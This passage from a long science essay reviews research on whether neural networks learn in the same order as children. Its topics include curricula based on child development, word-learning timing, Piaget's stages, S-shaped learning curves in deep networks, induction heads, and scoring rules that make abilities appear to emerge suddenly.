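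Padovani and colleagues explain that earlier studies of training on child-directed speech had conflicting results. In 2021, Huebner and colleagues reported that a model with five million weights, trained on five million words of child-directed speech, matched a model with 125 million weights trained on 30 billion words. But they measured this on Zorro, a test with a limited vocabulary, where knowing rarer words helps a model little. On broader tests, models trained on Wikipedia or books have usually done better.

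Salhan and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable result for a child's order. They trained models on child-directed speech in English, French, German, Chinese and Japanese, and found that orderings inspired by child development improved the models' grammar. These models also beat models trained on Wikipedia by more than ten per cent, but the text differed as well as the order, so this comparison can't show what the order contributed. It also conflicts with other research in English, French and German, where models trained on child-directed speech did worse than Wikipedia models on many grammar tests.

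BabyLM's winners have not relied on such speech either. It made up only about a tenth of the training data for the second edition's winning model, and the third edition's winner in the 10-million-word track used none.

### Tasks that need a simple start

Predicting text gives a model feedback on every word, so even a beginner can learn something from a difficult sentence. Other tasks give a reward only for complete success. If an animal or a network has to get ten yes-or-no choices right to earn a reward, guessing succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts, so a beginner gets almost no information about what to do. If a trainer teaches one choice at a time, half of the first guesses earn a reward.

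Animal trainers call this shaping. They reward simple actions first and demand the complete sequence later. *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (2024) analyses shaping mathematically for a learner that gets only occasional rewards and has to combine basic skills into a larger task. Starting with easy tasks has an obvious advantage for such a learner that it lacks in next-word prediction.

Training a network on simple tasks first can also make it behave more like an animal. Neuroscientists often compare animals with networks that start from random weights, but as Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024) point out in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, an animal comes to an experiment with a lifetime of experience. In 2025 the same researchers published a study of a task in which rats wagered their time on getting a reward. According to the abstract,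 reproduced by Neuroscience News, they first trained recurrent networks on simpler tasks that involved parts of the computation needed for the wagering task, which made training more efficient and brought the networks' behaviour closer to the rats'.

The researchers chose those simpler tasks by working out what the wagering task required, so they did not need to know the order in which young rats acquire skills. Much the same is true of Paperno (2022), *On Learning Interpreted Languages with Recurrent Models*, in which recurrent networks learned to interpret phrases in a simplified language. The networks succeeded only with a well-paced curriculum, plenty of data and phrases they could interpret from left to right. When one skill builds on another, teaching the more basic skill first can help any learner, whether or not children learn the two in that order.

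### Learning to see as an infant does

Newborns have blurred vision, which sharpens as they grow. In simulations by Vogelsang and colleagues (2018), which Rajesh and Gupta summarise, networks trained on blurred images first and clear ones later learned faster and developed features that worked better on unfamiliar images. This seems to conflict with the finding that a long period of early blur does lasting harm.

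The conflict is smaller than it looks. A network trained on blurred images learns filters for broad patterns, which can remain useful when a later image is distorted or unfamiliar and its details are misleading. These filters hurt performance if they replace filters for detail, but the network can still develop detail filters if the blur is brief or gradually decreases. The result also depends on the test, since the same network might become more accurate on poor photographs and less accurate on sharp ones.

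Rajesh and Gupta also designed a visual curriculum inspired by infants. Their network first learned to find edges in 200 outdoor photographs, then to recognise nine geometric shapes, and finally to sort photographs of ten kinds of object, such as churches and petrol pumps. They expected it to learn the last task faster than a network that started from random weights, but it didn't, and the earlier lessons seemed to hinder it. Rajesh and Gupta suspect that the network had adapted too closely to the drawings of shapes. Copying the general order of infant vision was not enough here, but they tested only one small network, and a better version of the curriculum might still work.

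The best visual evidence for teaching in a child's order comes from Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues (2023). In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, they used recordings from small cameras that babies wore on their heads at home, with about 40 hours from each of three age groups (two to four months, six to eight months, and ten to twelve months). Their main network learned by filling in hidden parts of short clips. They trained it on the three groups in order of age, in reverse order or on a random mixture, with the same amount of training each time. They tested how useful its internal features were for recognising actions and movements in other videos.

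The networks trained on the videos in order of age, from youngest to oldest, did best, and those trained in the reverse order did worst, although both used the same three sets of video. Two other training methods gave the same result, but with smaller differences. Networks trained only on the youngest group's videos were already ahead after the first stage, so the last set of videos alone can't explain the advantage. The order mattered less when the researchers trained the networks for longer, as Wu and colleagues also found with photographs.

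Sheybani and colleagues then looked for the cause. Very young babies can't move around much, so the view from their cameras changes slowly. It also tends to contain few edges. The researchers made new versions of the training data in which all three age groups were equally simple. In some, they replaced the clips with single frames, which removed the differences in speed. In others, they selected frames with about the same number of edges. Either change greatly reduced the gap between training in age order and training in reverse order.

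The babies' age therefore mattered mainly because it determined how simple and slow their videos were. If that is right, an engineer could get most of the benefit from any footage that starts slow and simple, without following a child's timetable. To show that the child's order has further value, researchers would have to find that it works better than another sequence that becomes faster and more complex at the same rate.

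## Do language models learn language in the order that children do?

Developers usually shuffle the training text, so they don't choose what a model learns first. The model still learns some things before others, and researchers can compare that order with a child's. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) summarises the usual timetable for children. Babies learn to distinguish the speech sounds of their language in their first year. Children then produce simple sentences from about 12 months, questions from about 30, and sentences with a clause inside them, such as "the girl that I met laughed", from about 42.

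### Three grammatical skills

Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, each with different random starting weights. Every 100 training steps, they tested the copies on 96 grammatical and semantic skills. The copies learned these skills in a similar order, so the researchers could compare that order with the children's.

The data on children came from Naama Friedmann and colleagues, who had made home recordings of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly six years. They counted a structure as learned if a child used it at least once in a sample of about 150 utterances, and they sorted 11 structures into three stages. Only three of the structures, one from each stage, had a counterpart among the tests for models.

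| Stage | What a child had to do | What a model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Say a simple sentence with the subject before the verb | Match the verb to its subject in a simple sentence |
| 2 | Ask a question with a word such as "what" | Match the verb to its subject in a question |
| 3 | Use a relative clause | Match the verb to its subject across a relative clause |

Of the 48 models, 46 acquired the three skills in the children's order. Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at $(1/6)^{46}$, or about $10^{-36}$. That figure assumes 46 independent learners, but the models shared one design and one training text. Their agreement shows that GPT-2 reliably follows this order on this text. It counts as only one match with children among six possible orders, so it can multiply the odds that children and models share a learning mechanism by six at most. The true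 factor is smaller, because relative clauses are more complex and rarer than simple sentences, so learners with different mechanisms are also likely to acquire simple sentences first. The researchers did not control for how often each structure occurs, and they name frequency as a possible cause of the order.

The models also hadn't really learned the third skill. A learner that matches each verb to the nearest noun will get "is" wrong in "the boy that the girls like is tall", but right in "the boy that the girl likes is tall". Where this shortcut fails, the models did no better than chance across relative clauses and barely reached chance in questions. A larger GPT-2, trained on far more text, got over 75 per cent of such cases right.

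The order also depends on the criterion for having learned a skill. For the comparison with children, a skill counted as learned once a model scored above 55 per cent on it. For the full set of tests, the model had to reach 90 per cent of its own final score, and agreement in simple sentences was then among the last skills learned. Evanson and colleagues suspect a flaw in the second criterion, since a model that never learns a skill well can reach 90 per cent of a low final score early by luck. They may be right, but the match with children is not firm, because it appears under one reasonable criterion and disappears under another.

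### From speech sounds to syntax

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside networks instead of testing their answers. They used a structural probe, a method that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had devised for syntax. Linguists can say how far apart two items are. In "the dog that barks is old", for instance, "dog" and "old" are directly linked in the grammatical tree, although three words separate them, while the neighbours "barks" and "is" are three links apart. The probe tests whether distances between the network's internal states reflect such distances. If $h_i$ is the network's activity for item $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the linguists' distance between items $i$ and $j$, the researchers look for the table of numbers $B$ that minimises

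$$\sum_{(i,j)} \Big|\, \lVert (h_i - h_j)B \rVert^2 - d_{ij} \,\Big|$$

They then measure how well the two sets of distances correlate on new items. A score of 1 would mean that both sets rank all pairs identically. Because $B$ can only stretch, rotate and combine the network's activity, the probe can't do much computation of its own.

Orhan and colleagues defined a distance for each of three levels of language.

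| Level | Distance between two items | Peak score, speech network | Peak score, text model (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | Features of articulation that two vowels don't share | 0.75 | Not tested |
| Word meaning | Steps between two nouns in WordNet, a map of categories and subcategories | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Syntax | Links between two words in the grammatical tree | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Orhan and colleagues report that three kinds of structure emerge in sequence during training, first sounds, then word meaning, then syntax. They found the whole sequence in one network, a version of wav2vec 2.0 with 94 million weights that learns by filling in hidden stretches of recorded speech. In the abstract, they also attribute a sequence of stages to text models, but those models take in whole tokens rather than sounds or letters, and the team did not probe them for speech sounds.

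The evidence for the middle step is weak. Networks trained on French, music or background noise can't have learned what English nouns mean, yet they scored about as high on English word meaning as networks trained on English speech. The scores therefore probably reflect how the words sound. For example, a "blackbird" is a kind of "bird", and the two words also sound alike. Orhan and colleagues accept this explanation for most of the speech networks' score and leave open whether word meaning comes before syntax.

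The remaining similarity is that sounds come before syntax, but a learner would get two items in the right order half the time by luck. Frequency makes that order even more likely. English has only about 40 speech sounds, so a learner encounters each of them far more often than most words or constructions, and one that only counted exposures would master the sounds first. Orhan and colleagues didn't separate common items from rare ones. Their controls do establish that the network learned something specific to English, since both the sounds and the syntax depended on training with English speech. But as Kendiukhov points out about probes in general, finding information in a network's activity doesn't prove that the network uses it.

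The models go through far more words than a child does. The structure of speech sounds emerged in the speech network after about a billion words, whereas a child hears about ten million in the first year. Across all their models, Orhan and colleagues put the gap at between 100 and 10,000 times. For the speech network, however, they counted every repetition. It trained on LibriSpeech, roughly 1,000 hours of audiobooks, or some nine million words at 150 words a minute. The network therefore had about as much distinct speech as a one-year-old has heard, but went through it more than a hundred times.

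### Recordings from developing brains

Linnea Evanson also led the study behind the statement that language models "recapitulate" the development of the brain. The participants were people aged 2 to 46 who had electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. They listened to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*, and the researchers tried to read features of the speech from the signals at more than 7,400 electrodes. Features of single sounds, such as whether a consonant is nasal, were about equally detectable at every age. Features of whole words, such as frequency and part of speech, were weaker in children aged 2 to 5 than in older children and adults.

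The researchers then repeated the analysis with the internal states of wav2vec 2.0 and of Llama 3.1, a text model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. They used each model both untrained and fully trained. Training improved Llama's match with brain activity more in the two older groups than in the youngest. For wav2vec 2.0, the match did not clearly change with age.

Evanson and colleagues compared only two conditions and tested no checkpoints in between, so their study doesn't show that Llama resembled a young child's brain before it resembled an adult's. The result also has a simpler explanation. A trained text model represents words, and older brains carry a stronger signal about words. The researchers found the same difference between age groups when they used a fixed list of word frequencies and parts of speech, so the difference can appear without any model development. To show a shared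 trajectory, researchers would have to find that early checkpoints match the youngest brains best and later checkpoints match older ones.

### When does a model learn a word?

Words allow a more demanding test, because there are hundreds of them and researchers know roughly when children start to say each one. Parents fill in a checklist of the words their child says. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's language, describes how researchers usually estimate a word's age of acquisition, the age at which half of children say it. They fit a curve in which the log-odds that a child of age $t$ says the word are $a + bt$, which puts the age of acquisition at $-a/b$. If $a$ is −9 and $b$ is 0.45 per month, the age of acquisition is 20 months.

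For a model, the counterpart is surprisal, the loss on one particular word. A model finds "ball" very surprising at first, even in "throw me the ball", and less so as training goes on. Researchers average the surprisal over many sentences at each checkpoint and fit an S-shaped curve:

$$s(x) = l + \frac{u - l}{1 + e^{(x - m)/c}}$$

Here $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the amount of training data, $u$ and $l$ are the surprisal before and after learning, and $c$ determines how gradual the fall is. The midpoint $m$ can serve as the word's learning point, so if surprisal falls from 12 to 4, the word counts as learned when surprisal passes 8.

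In 2022, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen compared when language models learned words during training with the ages at which children learn them. According to *Large Language Models* (2023), a discussion of what such models can contribute to the study of language, word frequency affected the models more than the children. Both learned a word later if it tended to occur in long utterances. The result left open whether the order in which a model learns words can tell us anything about children that word frequency alone can't.

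Feng and Frank (2026) tested whether language models learn words in the same order as children in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 4.67 million words of transcripts from cameras that children wore at home. They used a word's frequency, concreteness and grammatical class to predict the age at which children learn it, then added the models' ordering of the words as another predictor. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is lower for a closer fit and higher for each extra predictor, rose by 0.66, so the models' ordering improved the fit too little to offset the penalty for adding it.

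Feng and Frank also asked whether a model trained on one child's surroundings could predict which words that particular child would say. The model's apparent advantage vanished once they accounted for frequency. They then trained separate models on data from 16 children and measured how well each model predicted the speech around the other children. A simple model that counts sequences of up to five words produced nearly the same pattern of good and bad predictions, with a correlation of 0.91. At this scale, counting word sequences captures much of what the networks learn about a child's language. However, the training sets were smaller than a child's total input, and a better-trained model might still learn words in a more childlike order.

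In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) used three fully trained models to measure the surprisal of 225 Spanish nouns that children typically learn between 16 and 30 months. Nouns to which the models assigned a lower probability, and which therefore had higher surprisal, tended to be learned later, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. Frequency in speech to children correlated much more strongly with age of acquisition, at −0.59. Frequency and word length together explained 37.5 per cent of the variation in age of acquisition, and no measure of surprisal explained more than a further 1.1 per cent.

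That left more than half of the variation for the models to help explain. Surprisal from one of the same models did predict how long 45 Chilean adults looked at words while reading, even after Portillo López controlled for frequency and length. Surprisal can evidently help predict adults' reading times without helping to predict the order in which children learn words. The study doesn't test the order in which the models themselves learned words, however, because it used only fully trained models, whose training text was mostly for adults.

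The choice of checkpoint can also affect the result. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on 74 items with how difficult children find the same words. The correlation shrank with more training because the model got nearly every item right, leaving too few errors to rank the words by difficulty. A researcher who picks the checkpoint after seeing the correlations can report the highest one and make the model seem as similar to children as it was at any point in training.

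### "A" and "the"

English-speaking children use "a" and "the" early and almost without error. Some researchers suspect that they only repeat combinations they have heard, such as "the bathroom" and "a bath". One clue is that usually only 20 to 40 per cent of a child's nouns occur with both words. But a noun that a child says once can't occur with both, so a low overlap doesn't prove that the child lacks a rule. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) therefore calculated the overlap expected from a speaker who combines the two words freely with any noun, given how often each noun comes up and how strongly nouns tend to favour one of the two. For 12 children aged two to three, the expected overlap was 24.2 per cent and the actual overlap was 25.1 per cent.

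They then gave 45 language models the same conversations, with the child's "a" or "the" removed, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of the two words. They used these probabilities to calculate each model's overlap. If a noun comes up twice and the model assigns "the" a probability of 0.8 and "a" a probability of 0.2 each time, the chance that both words appear is $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2$, or 0.32. Thirty of the models passed this test, including several trained on about ten million words, compared with the estimated 10 to 20 million the children had heard.

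A second test examined whether the choice between "a" and "the" followed meaning. If a mother asks "Is it the dog?", a child who goes on talking about the same animal should say "the dog" again. But after "Have you ever had an itch?", a child with a particular itch in mind should switch to "the". Adults talking to each other switch articles about 21 per cent of the time when they reuse the other person's noun, and the children did so 23 per cent of the time. The small models that had passed the first test switched about 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Only two models passed both tests, one trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion.

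Children master the form and use of these words at nearly the same time, while models trained on a similar amount of language master only the form. Many of the models had probably trained on these same conversations, which makes their failure stronger evidence. Passing is weaker evidence, because it means only that the researchers found no significant difference from people across 12 sets of conversations. Vázquez Martínez and Yang tested finished models rather than checkpoints saved during training. For the course of learning, they cite a 2025 paper by Olivia La Fiandra and colleagues. According to its title, language models and children "have different learning trajectories" for these words.

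### Does grammar start with rules or examples?

The evidence on verbs gives more support to a similarity between models and children. Psychologists disagree about how children learn which nouns go with which verbs. On one account, children form general categories early. They understand new verbs from sentence structure and make errors like "you can't happy me", which they are unlikely to have heard. On the other, children first memorise what they hear, verb by verb, and generalise gradually.

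Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for signs of verb-by-verb and class-level learning in 450 checkpoints of GPT-2. Verbs of giving and verbs of motion can both come before "to the", but different nouns follow. A person might give something to the public or the family, and go to the airport or the scene. For every pair of verbs, they measured how much the model's predictions differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions and grows as they differ more. If the model memorised verb by verb, its predictions for "give" and "sell", both verbs of giving, should diverge before those for the two classes did.

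The classes separated first, about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. For two other classes, which include verbs like "meet" and "spray", both changes began at the same time. Individual verbs never began to differ before their classes separated. Jian and Manning also built a baseline that only counts which words occur near each verb. As it processed more text, its verbs of giving began to differ from one another first and formed a class later. Word counts alone therefore do not produce GPT-2's pattern, which makes this result better evidence than most of the matches in learning order.

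However, the model matches only one side of an unsettled dispute about how children learn. If children do start by memorising, GPT-2 learns differently from them. The model's categories were also not fully general, since it learned relative clauses at about step 950 for verbs like "speak" and at about step 1,900 for verbs of giving.

Jian and Manning also found a consistent order across constructions. GPT-2 learned which verbs take an object within the first 100 steps, then the verb classes, and relative clauses only after about 1,000 steps. Theories in which children build complex structures on simpler ones predict a similar order. Jian and Manning acknowledge that the frequency of the constructions could also produce this order.

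### Accelerating returns

Even if language models learned in the same order as children, the two could still differ in how much language they need. Feng and Frank estimate that young children are exposed to 10 to 100 million words, while many current language models are trained on one to ten trillion, which is ten thousand to a million times as many. Part of this gap exists because developers want models to do things that young children aren't expected to do, such as write computer code. But with small amounts of data, networks are unimpressive even at predicting everyday speech. In the home recordings, Feng and Frank's GPT-2 needed between 400,000 and 800,000 words, after careful tuning, to outperform the model that counts five-word sequences.

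The difference that Frank found, with word learning speeding up in children but not in models, is a possible reason for the gap. Frank starts from a picture of each word as a bucket. Every time a child hears the word, a drop falls in, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full. In an ordinary accumulator all drops are the same size, while in Frank's accelerating accumulator they grow as the child gets older. The model gives child $i$ an ability $\theta_i$ that depends on age $t$ in months, and word $j$ a difficulty $\delta_j$:

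$$P(\text{child } i \text{ says word } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i(t) - \delta_j}}{1 + e^{\theta_i(t) - \delta_j}}, \qquad \theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \ln\frac{t}{18} + \ln H$$

The term $\xi_i$ is the child's basic efficiency, $H$ is the number of waking hours in a month, and $\kappa_i$ is the acceleration.

Suppose half of children say a certain word at 18 months. In an ordinary accumulator, where $\kappa$ is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 24/18 by 24 months, so about 57 per cent of children would say it. If $\kappa$ is 10.6, Frank's lowest estimate for children, the odds rise by a factor of $(24/18)^{10.6}$, or about 21, so 95 per cent would say it. According to the fitted model, 99.5 per cent of children accelerate at least a little.

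For language models, Frank used the steepness of the surprisal curves, which is $1/(c \ln 10)$ in the formula for those curves. It has the same units as $\kappa$ and was about 1 for GPT-2. Following a single model through training might be misleading because it is trained on the same text repeatedly, so Frank also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million words upwards. They showed no acceleration either. Each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the loss that more data could still remove, at both small and large amounts of data.

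The parents' reports behind the children's figures also reflect how talkative a child is. A parent either ticks a word or doesn't, whereas surprisal falls gradually, and an all-or-nothing measure can make steady learning look as if it is accelerating. If a child starts saying a word once she has heard it 50 times, and she hears it at random moments but at a steady average rate, the chance that she says it is about 7 per cent at the age when the expected number of hearings is 40 and about 92 per cent when the expected number is 60. That corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 12, although every hearing counts the same.

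A fixed threshold would not explain Frank's other main finding, that children need fewer exposures for the words they learn later. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Frank, who estimated exposures from transcripts of speech to children, found this decline among nouns, verbs and grammatical words. The threshold may therefore explain part of the difference between 1 and 10.6, but probably not all of it.

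Frank considers two explanations for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, while a standard network has no such maturation. Children may also learn how to learn, for example by using words they know to work out a new one. A network could in principle do that too, and Frank cites work in which specially designed training enabled language models to learn new words from a few examples. Deaf children who first encounter a sign language at five or six could help separate the two explanations. Their memory has matured, but they have had little language to learn from, so if maturation causes the acceleration, they should learn their first signs much faster than toddlers learn their first words.

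## Are there real stages in training, and do they resemble a child's?

Stages come in a fixed order, but a learner must also perform in a distinct way during each one and change fairly rapidly between stages. A sapling always reaches one metre before two, but it doesn't have a one-metre stage. Frank found that children's word learning speeds up, but a child can learn faster without entering a new stage.

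### What Piaget required of a stage

Piaget's theory is the best-known stage theory of childhood. *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), a study of models that process images as well as text, outlines the theory's four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, infants learn, for instance, where one object ends and another begins. In the preoperational and concrete operational stages, children develop mental operations, which are actions they can carry out and reverse in thought. In the formal operational stage, which begins at about 11 or 12, they learn to reason abstractly and hypothetically.

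Piaget required three things of such stages:

- All children go through them in the same order, though not at the same ages.
- A new stage reorganises a child's thinking across many tasks at about the same time.
- Each stage builds on the last and incorporates what the child achieved in it.

In Piaget's conservation experiments, a five-year-old who watches someone pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one usually says there is now more water. An older child says the amount is the same, because pouring the water back would restore the original level. Piaget thought the older child had acquired a general ability to reverse actions in thought, which should help with every task that depends on it.

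Children's actual performance is more uneven. If someone rolls a ball of clay into a sausage, children typically understand at seven or eight that the amount of clay is unchanged, at nine or ten that its weight is unchanged, and only at 11 or 12 that its volume is unchanged. The three problems have the same logic, so a general reorganisation of thinking should let children solve all three at about the same age. Piaget knew about these delays and called them *décalage*, a term that describes them without explaining them.

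The psychologist Robert Siegler found unevenness even within a single task. A child adding 3 and 5 may count from one to eight, start at five and count up three more, remember the answer, or guess. Siegler found that most children use several of these methods, and that a child may solve the same problem in different ways on different days. He compared development to overlapping waves, in which a new method gradually becomes more common while older ones become less so. Averages can hide this variety. In a 1987 study, the average time children took on each sum fitted the theory that they always count up from the larger number, but the children reported doing so on only about a third of the problems.

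*A Small Math Model* (2025) describes a neural network based on this idea. For each problem, the program chooses at random between counting and other methods, favouring those with higher confidence. After each answer, it adjusts the method's confidence based on whether the answer was right. The mix of methods can therefore change a great deal without a new stage beginning at any one moment. However, the network's progress from small sums to large ones is not evidence about children, because the designers put the problems in that order.

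### How steady learning can produce a jump

A learner can also change in jumps while its way of learning stays the same. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) demonstrates this with the kind of linear network that Kleinman and colleagues used to study critical periods. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce its properties, such as being able to fly.

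The training data contain patterns in which a group of items shares a group of properties. The broadest distinguishes animals, which can move, from plants, which can't. Narrower patterns distinguish birds from fish and trees from flowers. Each pattern has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the data it accounts for, and broad patterns are usually stronger because they involve more items.

Let $a$ be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far. If the network has two layers, starts with very small weights and learns in small steps, then

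$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

which is Kleinman and colleagues' equation for a single pathway, with $\tau$ again setting the overall speed. The factor $a$ comes from having two layers, because the weights in each layer can improve only in proportion to those in the other. A pattern that the network has barely begun to learn therefore grows very slowly at first.

To solve the equation, collect the terms in $a$ on one side and split the fraction:

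$$\frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{s-a}\right)da = \frac{2}{\tau}\,dt$$

Integrating from a starting value $a_0$ gives

$$\ln\frac{a}{s-a} - \ln\frac{a_0}{s-a_0} = \frac{2st}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. When the network has learned half of the pattern, $a$ equals $s/2$ and the first logarithm is zero, so the time needed is

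$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With a starting value of 0.001, the network has learned half of a pattern of strength 3 by $(\tau/6)\ln 2999$, or about $1.33\tau$, and half of a pattern of strength 1 by $(\tau/2)\ln 999$, or about $3.45\tau$. The same solution gives the times at which the network has learned 10 and 90 per cent of each pattern.

| Share of the pattern learned | Strength 3 | Strength 1 |
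|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97τ | 2.35τ |
| 50% | 1.33τ | 3.45τ |
| 90% | 1.70τ | 4.55τ |

Between $1.70\tau$ and $2.35\tau$, the network has nearly learned the strong pattern and hardly begun to learn the weak one, so its performance changes little. An observer would see two periods of rapid change with a pause between them. Smaller starting weights make the changes look more sudden. If the weak pattern starts at 0.000001, it reaches its halfway point at $6.91\tau$, but still takes only $2.2\tau$ to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

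A network with one layer instead follows $\tau\,db/dt = s - b$, where $s$ is a pattern's strength and $b$ is how much of it the network has learned. Starting from zero, the network learns half of every pattern by about $0.69\tau$, whatever the pattern's strength. The order of learning and the jumps therefore depend on the network's depth as well as on the data.

Children also generally distinguish broad categories before finer ones, although they say "dog" before they say "animal". Saxe and colleagues argue that infants make the broad distinctions before they can talk, and that some names are more common than others. They acknowledge that people often learn intermediate categories first, even in experiments with invented categories that control for frequency. Their theory allows for this, because the intermediate pattern can be the strongest if the groups at that level differ sharply enough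 from one another.

Mistakes are a more telling similarity. Children sometimes believe things that nobody taught them, for example that worms have bones. In the network, the prediction that a salmon can fly first rises and then falls. As the network learns what animals have in common, it generalizes the canary's ability to fly to the salmon, until it learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer network never makes such temporary errors, so the steady accumulation of facts can't explain them. But psychologists already knew about the children's mistakes, so the theory did not predict anything new here.

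Current language models are transformers, which are far from linear. Jones and McClelland (2025), in *Extending a Mathematical Theory of the Emergence of Knowledge from the Experience*, trained a tiny transformer on 92 three-word sentences, such as "robin can fly". It first learned which words tend to follow "can" or "has", whatever the subject. Then it learned to distinguish plants from animals, later trees from flowers, and finally one tree from another. For a while it became more likely to predict "leaves" after "pine has", because every other plant in the data has leaves, but it later corrected the mistake.

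The linear network meets two of Piaget's requirements for stages. It learns patterns in an order determined by the data, and learning to tell animals from plants changes its predictions for every item at once. But the later patterns do not build on the earlier ones. The equation for learning one pattern doesn't include how much the network has learned of any other. If the distinction between animals and plants were removed from the data, the network would still learn to tell birds from fish at exactly the same point in training. So a fixed order isn't evidence that each step depends on the one before it.

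### Sudden changes in language models

Full-sized language models also start with simple regularities. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes a 2024 study by Tyler Chang and colleagues that compared networks of about 124 million weights with tables of word counts. The networks' predictions were most similar to the frequencies of single words after about 1,000 training steps, and later to counts of two-word sequences, then three, four and five. The "babbling" that Kendiukhov lists as a stage of training probably corresponds to the first period, when a model gives common words a high probability in any context. An infant's babbling is practice in making speech sounds, which a text model never produces.

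A more abrupt change follows, when a transformer learns to reuse information from earlier in the same text. If a story mentions "Mrs Pemberton" and later has "Mrs" again, "Pemberton" is a good guess for the next word, even if the name never appeared in training. Transformers do this with two attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier tokens. The first head records, at each position, which token came just before. The second, in a later layer, finds a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. Researchers call this second head an induction head.

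Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied this change in 34 transformers in 2022. Kendiukhov reports that it occurred in every model with more than one layer, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. One-layer models, which can't link two heads in this way, did not show it. To measure how much a model benefits from context, researchers compare its loss late in a passage with its loss near the beginning. Before the change, the difference was less than 0.15, which makes the probability of the correct token at most about 16 per cent higher late in the passage. The change is abrupt only compared with the whole of training. Going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens takes as long as all the training before it, but would be less than a thousandth of pretraining in a run as long as Olmo 3's.

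Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages without deciding in advance which skills to test. They trained a two-layer transformer with about three million weights and estimated how much its weights could vary without making its predictions noticeably worse. Consider all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the lowest. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

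$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the range of acceptable values is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is one half. If the loss is $w^4$, the bottom of the valley is flatter and $\lambda$ is one quarter. A low coefficient means many small changes to the weights make no difference, which is a sign of a simpler solution.

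Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient through training and marked a boundary wherever it briefly stopped rising or falling. They then checked what the model had learned in each of the five resulting stages.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and begins to use word position |
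| 6,500–8,500 | Forms the heads that record the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and begins to benefit from context |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The model's stages are periods of change separated by pauses, while Piaget's are the settled ways of thinking between changes. But in at least one case, the model met Piaget's requirement that later achievements build on earlier ones. Between training steps 900 and 6,500, the attention heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to exchange information, before there was any sign of the mechanism in their attention patterns or the model's predictions.

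Retraining the model from different random weights produced similar stages, but Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that the stages are universal. In a second experiment, a transformer trained on a statistical task got worse at handling unusual inputs during two of the stages. The researchers have not shown that changes in the coefficient cause the changes in ability.

An earlier way of predicting can also hinder a later one. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, small transformers had to work out which symbols tend to follow which in a new random sequence. They began with uniform guesses, then relied on how often each symbol had appeared, and then switched rapidly to the correct solution, which uses pairs of symbols. The paper presents evidence that the simpler solution delayed the correct one. This kind of intermediate stage hinders later learning instead of supporting it,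 as Saphra suspects easy lessons do.

Many skills also develop over the same period, like the strategies Siegler described in children. When Evanson and colleagues followed GPT-2 through training, even the skills it mastered last had been improving since the first steps. If skills are ordered by when they pass a threshold, they can therefore seem to develop in stages even when they are improving at the same time.

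### Can the scoring rule create a jump?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, which small models seemed to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly had. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, performance can improve steadily for a long time before the score rises.

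Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each token right. Its chance of a perfect answer is then $p^{10}$.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Some tests count a long answer as correct only if every token is right. On such a test, a model that improves from 50 to 70 per cent accuracy on each token seems to have learned almost nothing, while the same-sized improvement from 79 to 99 per cent seems like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues replaced these all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones, such as the loss, and found that most of the curves became smooth. Tests of children can mislead in the same way, since psychologists usually record a conservation task as passed or failed.

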